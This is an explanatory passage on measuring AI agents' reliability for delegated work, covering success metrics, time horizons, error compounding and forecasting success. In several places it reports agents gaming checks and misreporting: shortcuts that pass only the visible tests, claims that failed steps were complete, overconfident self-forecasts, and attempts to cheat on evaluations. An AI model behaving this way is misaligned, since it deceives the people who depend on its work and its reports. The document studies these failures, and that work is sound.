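When two agents do the same jobs, the firm should look at the jobs where only one agent succeeded. If there are six such jobs and the same agent succeeded at all of them, equally good agents would produce a result that lopsided about 3% of the time. With only three or four such jobs, any difference is weak evidence that one agent is better.

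### Running the same job more than once

Running each job several times shows whether the agent fails on particular jobs or unpredictably on all of them. Suppose an agent attempts five jobs five times each and succeeds 5, 5, 4, 2 and 0 times. Its overall success rate is 16 out of 25, or 64%.

The same results give pass^3, the chance that three attempts at a job all succeed. For the third job, there are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of them include only successes, so its pass^3 is 0.4. The fourth and fifth jobs each have fewer than three successes, so they score 0. The average over the five jobs is (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 48%. The same method gives 78% for pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. Retrying is unlikely to help with the fifth job, which failed in all five runs.

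Repeating the same jobs is less useful than running new ones when the firm wants to estimate the overall success rate. Twenty jobs run five times each give 100 results, but runs of the same job tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per job and ρ is the correlation between them. With five runs per job and a correlation of 0.5, someone has to review all 100 results to get an estimate about as precise as 33 separate jobs would give.

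NIST, the US government's standards institute, warns in *New Report* that common analyses of benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance, such as an agent's success rate on the 20 jobs in a trial and its success rate on all jobs of that kind. NIST describes statistical models that estimate how hard each task is and how much different sources contribute to the variation in results.

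### Measuring reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four dimensions drawn from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It measures them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

They measure consistency of outcome by averaging (2p̂ − 1)² across tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. The five jobs above score 1, 1, 0.36, 0.04 and 1, for an average of 0.68. The fifth job scores 1 because the agent always fails it, so a high consistency score doesn't mean an agent is any good.

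An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, which would have reduced the example's score to 0.60. The Princeton team corrected the error after several readers pointed it out. The new formula describes the observed runs, but it somewhat overstates consistency when there are few of them. If an agent's true chance of success is 50%, five runs give an average score of 0.2, although its true consistency is 0.

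The other metrics need extra information or extra runs. Here are invented results for the same agent, whose normal success rate is 64%:

| What the metric covers | Formula | Invented result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of outcome | Average of (2p̂ − 1)² | The five jobs above | 0.68 |
| Consistency of steps | 1 − average difference between runs | Difference of 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Consistency of cost | exp(−standard deviation / mean) | Deviation is 28% of the mean | 0.76 |
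| Robustness to tool faults | Success rate with faults / normal rate | 61% / 64% | 0.95 |
| Robustness to changed formats | Success rate with changes / normal rate | 64% / 64% | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | Success rate with rewording / normal rate | 54% / 64% | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (c − y)² | Always claims 80% confidence | 0.74 |

In the last formula, c is the agent's stated confidence that it succeeded, and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. An agent does well on this measure, known as the Brier score, if it is confident when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues also measure calibration and discrimination separately. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether it is more confident about its successes than its failures. An agent that always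 claims 80% has no discrimination, so its confidence can't help the firm decide which tables to check.

To get an overall score, Rabanser and colleagues average the metrics within each dimension and then average the dimensions. Consistency here is 0.75, robustness 0.93 and predictability 0.74, for an overall reliability of 0.81.

They leave safety out of this average, so that a good score elsewhere can't hide rare but serious harm. Safety is

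1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where a violation means breaking a rule such as "never delete customer records". Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. If the agent committed one minor and one serious violation in 25 runs, its score would be 1 − 0.08 × 0.625 = 0.95. That looks excellent, even though the agent did serious harm in one run out of 25. The firm should read the violations themselves.

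### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each agent five times under identical conditions on each of 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed data formats and the names used by tools. They asked the agents for their confidence after each task and used an AI judge to find safety violations.

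Accuracy rose much more over those 24 months than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents generally handled failing tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The newest models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

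On Princeton's tracker, the 15 agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. Robustness had little room to improve, since even the least robust agent scored 0.84, but predictability rose from 0.43 for the least accurate agent to 0.80–0.84 for the four most accurate. Consistency most clearly supports the researchers' conclusion, since an agent with 28% accuracy scored 0.76 and the most accurate agent scored 0.77. But a weak agent can be consistent by failing the same tasks every time, so consistency is most useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy, such as the two with 79% accuracy that scored 0.84 and 0.78.

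Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and the AI judge may have made mistakes. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. Where they could, they also set the models to vary their output as little as possible, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. Neither benchmark has tasks that last for days, so the results may not carry over to a job like the migration.

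Rabanser and colleagues agree that enough capability would make reliability redundant, but only for agents close to perfect accuracy, which current ones are not. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes work without supervision would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the last, so they don't expect the draft's trend to continue in a straight line, which would make agents fully reliable in about three years.

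The objection is stronger when the stakes are low. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, the required rate is 82%, and nobody will review the work, the firm should delegate regardless of the pattern of failures. Knowing the pattern helps when the firm can act on it by giving certain jobs to its engineer, reviewing outputs the agent marks as uncertain, or letting the agent try again.

For high-stakes work, a firm couldn't easily confirm that an agent had become good enough that reliability was no longer a concern. Showing a 99.9% success rate with 95% confidence would take 2,995 straight successes. At the review rate given earlier for eight-hour jobs, checking them would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

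## Projecting from short tests to long tasks

A trial of month-long jobs would take far more time than most firms can spare. A month of skilled work is about 167 hours, so checking one job takes about 45 hours at the review rate in the earlier examples (27% of the working time). Showing an 82% success rate requires 16 straight successes, and checking them would take one reviewer more than four months. The vendor might have replaced the agent by then, and few firms have 16 finished month-long projects to test it on. Principals therefore test agents on short tasks and extrapolate to long ones.

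### How errors compound

The simplest extrapolation assumes that a job has n stages, all of which must succeed, and that the agent succeeds at each independently with probability p. The whole job then succeeds with probability pⁿ.

Suppose the firm wants to move four linked tables (customers, orders, invoices and refunds) without anyone checking the work in between, and one bad table would spoil the whole job. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on single tables would finish all four correctly only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. The firm also isn't certain that its agent is that good. After the 20-job trial, an agent that passed had a 95% chance of being good and a 5% chance of being poor, with a 60% success rate. Its chance of finishing the four-table job is

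0.95 × 0.9⁴ + 0.05 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 63%.

If the value, costs and possible loss are each four times those of a single table, the required success rate is still 82%, which the agent meets for one table but not for four.

| Linked tables | Chance of success at 90% per table | Rate per table needed for 82% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% |
| 4 | 66% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 98% |
| 20 | 12% | 99% |

The last row represents roughly a month of work. A firm that wanted to show a 99% success rate on single tables would need 299 straight successes, so it would still have to run many tests even if it used the compounding model.

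The model can also be wrong in either direction. Its estimate is too low if failures are concentrated in certain kinds of work. An agent that handles four out of five databases perfectly and always fails on the fifth has an 80% success rate on single tables. Its success rate on four linked tables from the same database is also 80%, but the model predicts 0.8⁴, or 41%. The estimate is also too low if the agent can recover from mistakes, for example by noticing halfway through the orders table that some customer numbers don't match and going back to fix them. The estimate is too high if later stages are harder, either in themselves or because of the agent's earlier work. A customer table might pass every check and still have an awkward structure that causes trouble two days later.

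### METR's time horizon

Another approach measures how an agent's success rate changes with task length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimates a horizon from those tasks.

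METR times skilled people on each task, usually over about four attempts, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three engineers succeed in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours and a fourth fails, the task's length is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4.5, which is 3 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead. The agent then attempts each task several times, and an automatic grader decides whether each attempt succeeded, regardless of how long it took.

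METR's original method then fits a curve to each agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the agent's ability, and β determines how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by the same factor. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

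The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. On the older version of the suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply that β is about 0.41, so each doubling in task length multiplies the odds of success by about two thirds. On the same curve, the agent meets the firm's required success rate of 82% for tasks of up to about 22 minutes. A firm that read only the 50% figure and gave the agent five-hour jobs could expect about half of them to fail.

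*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a horizon also isn't the length of time an agent can work unattended. An agent might take ten minutes to finish a task that would take a person five hours, or work all night on one that would take a person an hour.

Even on METR's own tasks, the time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models with a more flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better than the standard one. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is near the upper end of this flat range, where a small error in the estimated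 success rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

### The limits of the suite

Time Horizon 1.1 has few tasks long enough to test the best current agents. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. If an agent passed all five, the firm could conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent's success rate on such tasks was above 55%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated".

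METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It added the last model on the chart, Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026 with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol a month later depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated the model's attempts to cheat. To assess Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks over ten business days, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". A firm comparing the leading agents therefore can't rely on METR's time-horizon task suite for a precise horizon.

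METR's best-known projection is about future models, while the firm needs to know how far one existing agent's success rate will fall when its tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that, if the trend continued and the results carried over to real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many month-long tasks within five years.

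### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests a simple answer. He considers an agent with a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, much as a radioactive substance decays:

p(t) = 0.5^(t/T),

where T is the 50% horizon. This is the compounding model with very short stages. It makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, because 0.5^0.32 is about 0.8.

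For Claude Opus 4.5, a third of the 50% horizon would be about 93 minutes, much longer than the 27 minutes from METR's curve. The two models agree at 4 hours 49 minutes, where both give 50%, and then move apart:

| Human time for the task | METR's curve | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours (a week) | 22% | 0.3% |
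| 167 hours (a month) | 11% | Almost 0% |

For a week-long task, one curve gives a success rate about 70 times as high as the other. The older suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so any projection to a week or a month depends largely on the choice of curve.

Both could be partly right. If each kind of task has its own half-life, then as tasks get longer, the average success rate falls more slowly than a single half-life would predict, because the agent keeps succeeding at the kinds it does well. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A constant half-life would put the second figure near 21%. Staff choose which tasks to give the agents, which may also flatten the decline. Naam,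 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do on real company work. For a single job, such as the migration, the average over many kinds of task may be far too high or far too low.

### The horizon residual

A firm can check its extrapolation by comparing it with some full-length runs. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, set out how to do this. The testers divide a long task into stages, each with its own acceptance test. They start the agent at each stage with the earlier stages already complete, and measure qᵢ, its chance of passing stage i. If there is one fixed path and every stage is necessary, the predicted success rate for the whole task is the product of these chances. They then let the same agent do the whole task without interruption. The horizon residual is

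Γ = ln(predicted success rate / observed success rate).

In their example, a programming agent has to make four independent repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. The predicted chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%. If the agent actually completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted.

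A residual near zero means ordinary compounding is enough to explain the failures on the long task. A negative one means the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it learns from earlier stages or corrects its own mistakes. A positive one means it does worse, but the residual alone isn't enough to tell why. The long record of earlier work might distract the agent, its earlier changes might have damaged the files, or it might have lost track of the goal.

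Splitting the residual by stage can help narrow this down. If rᵢ is the agent's chance of passing stage i during a full run after passing all the earlier ones, the residual is the sum of ln(qᵢ / rᵢ) over the stages. Peng and colleagues give illustrative values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for these terms across the four repairs. The agent falls furthest below the prediction on the third repair, so the testers should look there first, though the mistake behind it may date from an earlier repair.

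The prediction depends on how the testers set up each starting point. An agent that starts moving the invoices with correct files and an empty conversation has an easier job than one that has already worked for two days. If the firm wants a forecast, it should probably include a realistic history in the test, while a fresh start is more useful for finding out whether the history hurts the agent's performance. The supplied files may also differ from those the agent would have produced. If the agent would have numbered customers differently from the firm's engineer, its success at moving invoices into the engineer's tables may not predict whether it can move them into its own.

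Full runs usually account for most of the uncertainty. With mᵢ tests of stage i, m₀ full runs, and an observed success rate of P, Peng and colleagues give the approximate variance of the residual as

Σ (1 − qᵢ) / (mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P) / (m₀P).

In the four-repair example, 20 tests of each repair and ten full runs would give a standard error of almost 1 nat, which makes an estimate of 1.41 very imprecise. With 100 full runs, the standard error would fall to about 0.37. The formula treats the tests as independent, so for real results the researchers recommend resampling whole tasks instead.

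### When agents inherit their own mistakes

Several programming benchmarks have tested agents both on separate stages of a task and on the same stages done continuously. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains are three bugs long, and the bugs in each chain affect overlapping parts of the code. Seven models attempted each bug twice, once starting from code in which humans had correctly fixed all the earlier bugs, and once from the code the model itself had left.

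On average, the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own. GPT-5.5's results show where the difference arose:

| Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| The agent's own | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

GPT-5.5 fixed more of the later bugs when it started from correct code, so those bugs weren't harder in themselves. In the basic harness, 48% of the failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same model had fixed from correct code. Where Jin and colleagues could trace the problem to a particular file, the agent had usually changed too little earlier in the chain. Some of those omissions are excusable, because a later test may depend on a change that nobody had asked for.

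However, the agents fixed every bug in a chain almost as often in continuous work as in the separate tests (17.0% and 20.0% of chains), a horizon residual of only about 0.16 nats. A chain counts as a failure once the agent misses one bug, so missing later bugs as well can't lower this figure. Most of the drop in individual fixes therefore probably comes from chains in which the agent had already failed. A firm that needs all four tables to be correct could have relied on a prediction like this one, at least for chains this short. The prediction would have been far too optimistic for a firm that hoped to use whichever tables were correct.

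In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an even larger gap over longer sequences. They reconstructed the development of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a substantial feature or change that may depend on earlier ones. Models scored above 80% on separate milestones, but the best score in continuous work was Claude Opus 4.6's 38.03%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

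Each of these scores combines the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass with a measure of how much existing code it breaks, so it isn't a success rate and can't be used in the formula pⁿ. For example, an agent that makes only 12 of 16 required tests pass and breaks four others still scores about 76%. No agent fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones. Over time, the agents added features at a fairly steady pace but did more and more damage to features that already worked. A stage test that checks only the new work would miss this damage. In the migration, the firm should check the customer table again after the agent has moved the refunds.

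Both benchmarks tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested more recent models on 69 programming projects with 5 to 15 steps, each with a time limit of two to four hours. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of the projects.

That is still far better than the roughly 1% that compounding would suggest for a typical eight-step project (0.568⁸). Successes came in runs, and across all nine models, an agent passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success but only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. This may be partly because certain projects suited the agents better from the start and partly because failed steps left bad code behind. Testing the steps from correct starting code would help separate the two explanations, but Zeng and colleagues haven't yet done so. Either way, a firm shouldn't raise the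 average success rate per step from a continuous run to a power, because that average includes many steps that the agent attempted after it had already failed.

Agents' own reports are a poor guide to where a run went wrong. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problems. Only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, so few failures were due to a lack of time. Agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, and tests based on a misreading of the instructions will confirm it.

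Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, studied much simpler tasks, such as following a hidden chain of links one step at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded at that task every time with two or four steps, 87% of the time with eight, and only 13% of the time with 16. Compounding the eight-step result would have predicted about 76% for 16 steps. Across the study's long runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, so p was not constant even on these simpler tasks.

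These results deserve caution because the tasks are artificial and the models are old. Mittal's projections for other benchmarks also don't follow from the paper's formula. With a success rate of 0.61 per step, an eight-step task should succeed about 2% of the time (0.61⁸), but the paper gives 42%.

The harness matters more on long tasks, because some of its functions run only after hours of work. Many harnesses shorten the conversation when it gets too long for the model. In ChainSWE, the average drop from separate to continuous work was 33% in a harness that kept the full history and 40% in one that summarised it. Mittal also found that success fell faster with length when the harness removed earlier messages. A short test may end before the harness starts shortening the conversation.

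*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks. Until one can, a firm needs at least a few full-length runs of its own.

### Staged tests and a few full runs

For the four linked tables, the firm can start with past jobs that it knows turned out well. It divides each job into four stages, decides what counts as acceptable at each, and tests the agent on every stage from a correct starting point. If the success rates are 97%, 95%, 98% and 96%, their product is about 87%, which is above the required 82%. The firm should record this prediction before starting any full runs, so that it can't adjust the method afterwards to fit the results.

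If the prediction had been 60%, full runs would probably not be worth their cost. The firm could give the agent a shorter job instead, or have an engineer check each table before the agent starts the next.

To test the 87% prediction, the firm could have the agent complete eight different past jobs from start to finish, using the planned harness and with no corrections along the way. Reviewing the runs would take about 69 hours. If the prediction is right, the chance that four or fewer runs succeed is only 1.4%, so that result would be strong evidence that the agent does worse on long jobs than on separate stages. The firm could then find the first stage that failed in each failed run, repair the files, and let the agent try that stage again. If the agent now succeeds, its earlier work probably caused the failure.

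A good result is less conclusive, because eight runs can reveal a large shortfall but are too few to confirm that the agent meets the required rate. Seven successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 47% to almost 100%. An agent with a true rate of only 50% would still succeed in five or more of the eight runs over a third of the time.

For the same amount of review, staged tests estimate the overall success rate only slightly more precisely than full runs. If the agent succeeds at each stage 96% of the time, ten tests of each of the four stages give a standard error of about 13% of the overall success rate, and ten full runs do almost as well. The advantage of staged tests is that the firm can reuse their results. Results for moving a customer table apply to every migration that includes one, and the firm may already have some from its trial. Staged tests also don't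 require a collection of finished month-long projects.

For a month-long job, the firm may manage only one or two full runs, which provide very little statistical evidence. It can learn more by lengthening the job gradually, from one table to two, then four, then eight, and comparing each result with the prediction. This also keeps each extrapolation short, which matters because different models' predictions diverge as the job gets longer. If an agent succeeds half the time at the longest length tested, the half-life model predicts a 25% success rate at twice that length, and a curve like Claude Opus 4.5's predicts 40%. At eight times the length, the predictions are 0.4% and 23%.

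## Forecasting success on one particular task

An 80% success rate is an average over a group of tasks. The agent might be almost certain to move one table correctly and almost certain to fail on the next. If a firm could predict which tables the agent would fail on, it could give those to its engineer. The firm can try to forecast success on a single task by comparing the task's demands with the agent's abilities, or by asking the agent how likely it is to succeed.

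### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent will succeed on six of the next ten tables. Forecaster A gives every table a 60% chance. Forecaster B gives 95% to the six successes and 85% to the four failures. A is perfectly calibrated, because the agent succeeds on 60% of the tables, but has no discrimination. B discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident, with an average forecast of 91%.

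Overconfidence is easier to fix than A's identical forecasts. After enough results, the firm would notice that tables with an 85% forecast always fail, and could adjust the forecasts. But no adjustment would help the firm choose between tables that all have the same forecast.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5, no better than guessing, and B scores 1. To measure calibration, researchers often group similar forecasts and average the gap between each group's forecast and its success rate. The result, called the expected calibration error, is 0 for A and 0.37 for B.

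### Comparing abilities with demands

Item response theory, a method from psychological testing, places test-takers and questions on the same scale. In its one-parameter form, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty. An agent with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of success on a task of difficulty 1, and a 27% chance on a task of difficulty 3. To reach the firm's required 82%, the agent's ability must exceed the difficulty by about 1.5. The Elo formula has the same shape, with a rival agent in place of the task.

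Testers normally estimate a task's difficulty, b, from many agents' attempts at it, but no agent has attempted the firm's next table. A single ability score also can't describe an agent that reasons well but often misses facts buried in old emails.

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by rating each task from its content. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, or how unusual the task is, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

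The model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Here is how an invented agent might compare with the firm's orders table:

| Scale | Task's demand | Agent's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.6 |
| Knowledge of formal sciences, including computing | 3 | 4.8 |
| Identifying relevant information | 4 | 3.2 |

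The agent is strong enough on two of the scales, but will probably fail because it can't pick out the facts that matter. Based on the third row alone, the one-parameter curve would give it a 31% chance of success. To improve the odds, the firm could lower the demand by collecting those facts for the agent.

Profiles can be more informative than benchmark labels. For example, a small DeepSeek model's scores varied widely on four tests that their creators all say measure reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier part of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the harder part of OlymMATH. A typical GSM8K question has a quantitative demand of about 2, far below the model's ability of 4.5, while the harder part of OlymMATH has many demands of 4 or 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH questions but much more scientific knowledge.

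### How well ADeLe predicts

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o give 19 ratings to each of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. They then ran 15 language models on the questions and, for each model, trained a simple statistical program to predict success from the ratings.

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
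|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These are averages weighted toward stronger models. Using a model's average score as the forecast for every question gives an AUROC of 0.5. A language model trained to predict success directly from the text did as well as ADeLe on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones.

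Microsoft's research summary *ADeLe* claims roughly 88% accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the paper is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is for familiar tasks and doesn't measure accuracy. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success would have been 71% accurate, with an AUROC of only 0.5.

The firm's migration is most like an unfamiliar benchmark, and 0.75 may be too high even for one. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 on unfamiliar benchmarks for reasoning models, and by less for the others. They also tested only written questions, without tools or long sequences of actions. They describe agents as a possible extension, and in a later note the ADeLe Team still calls for new versions to keep up with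 stronger models and agents.

Running an agent version on 16,108 tasks would cost about $828,000, at the $51.41 per task that Claude Opus 5.5 cost on GDPx. In the 2025 version, a much smaller selection of questions gave nearly the same ability profiles, so the real cost might be far lower. Until someone builds an agent version, a firm can use the scales as a checklist but shouldn't treat the result as a probability of success.

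The ADeLe Team compares METR's time horizon to ADeLe's volume scale, so a forecast based only on human working time uses just one of the 18 scales. Volume still matters, because errors compound even when no single step is difficult.

### Whether abilities carry over

Ability profiles can predict performance on new tasks only if different tasks draw on some of the same abilities. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* by training an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on one family of tasks and measuring it on others. The training set had 363 long office-type tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers, and none involved software engineering.

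| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back tasks from the same family | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The model improved on all five outside benchmarks, including the programming ones. Some of the improvement may come from better working habits. On 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines, down from 416.

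However, the gain on similar tasks was 17.5 points, two to six times the gains elsewhere. Mehta and colleagues completed only one full training run and claim no statistical significance. Their training tasks also reused some of Toolathlon's tools, which may help explain why it had the largest gain of the outside benchmarks. A firm can take better results on office work as a hint that an agent has improved at database work, but it can't calculate one score from the other.

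### Asking the agent

An agent can read the firm's request and files before forecasting, so it may notice difficulties that no general profile covers. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. For each task, a second copy of the model estimated the chance of success before the work, when it could read the code but not run it, and again after reviewing the finished fix.

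| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Faulty tasks may explain some of this overconfidence, since a good fix can fail an unfair test. But even if 30% of the tasks were impossible, GPT-5.2-Codex would have solved only half of the rest, far below its forecast of 73%.

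Seeing the finished work didn't improve the forecasts, and may have made them worse. AUROC was lower afterwards for all three models, though the differences are too small to be conclusive with 100 tasks. In one task, the forecaster first estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know an exact setting in the Chromium browser. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading a plausible-looking fix, but the fix failed.

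Forecasts made during a task were no more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell in 97% of its runs, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) likewise found that Claude models became worse at telling successes from failures as they worked through SWE-bench Verified tasks, while most OpenAI models improved slightly.

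Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. The share of failed tasks given a success forecast of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered forecasts for good and bad fixes by almost the same amount, and adjusting its original forecasts to match past results corrected the overconfidence much better. Weak evidence suggests the instruction also helped the other two models tell good fixes from bad ones. The instruction raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

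Training may eventually produce better forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent when its stated confidence at each step matches the final outcome. In three simulated environments, this raised a small model's AUROC from near chance to 0.68–0.85. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, which is what a firm needs to know when deciding whether to delegate. It was worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. The result may not carry over to a company's database, which is much more complex than these environments.

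### Work that passes only the visible tests

Newer agents are still overconfident about long work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Each model attempted each task eight times. The agents had example cases to work with but were scored on hidden ones. Scores run from 0%, for no improvement on the starting solution, to 100%, for the estimated best attainable result, so they aren't success rates.

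On the 21 tasks where the researchers could score both sets of cases, the three strongest models scored 64% on the visible cases and 48% on the hidden ones. In software engineering, about one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up a version of the programming language Python but added shortcuts that helped only with particular practice programs.

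After each run, the researchers gave the same model the log and asked it to predict its scores. The models overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average, and their 80% confidence ranges contained the hidden score in only 55% of runs. On 14 tasks where the models accurately predicted their scores on the visible examples, they still underestimated how much lower their hidden scores would be, predicting a gap of 7 points when the actual gap was 20.

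Cole and colleagues chose the 14 tasks after seeing the results, and they built the benchmark from tasks that leading agents found hard. The size of the gap also depends on the examples. It was about 3 points or less on five of the nine tasks whose visible and hidden cases came from the same source, and it was largest when the hidden cases involved something new, such as an unfamiliar machine. In the migration, an agent that tests its scripts only on recent orders could easily miss the old meaning of status code 7.

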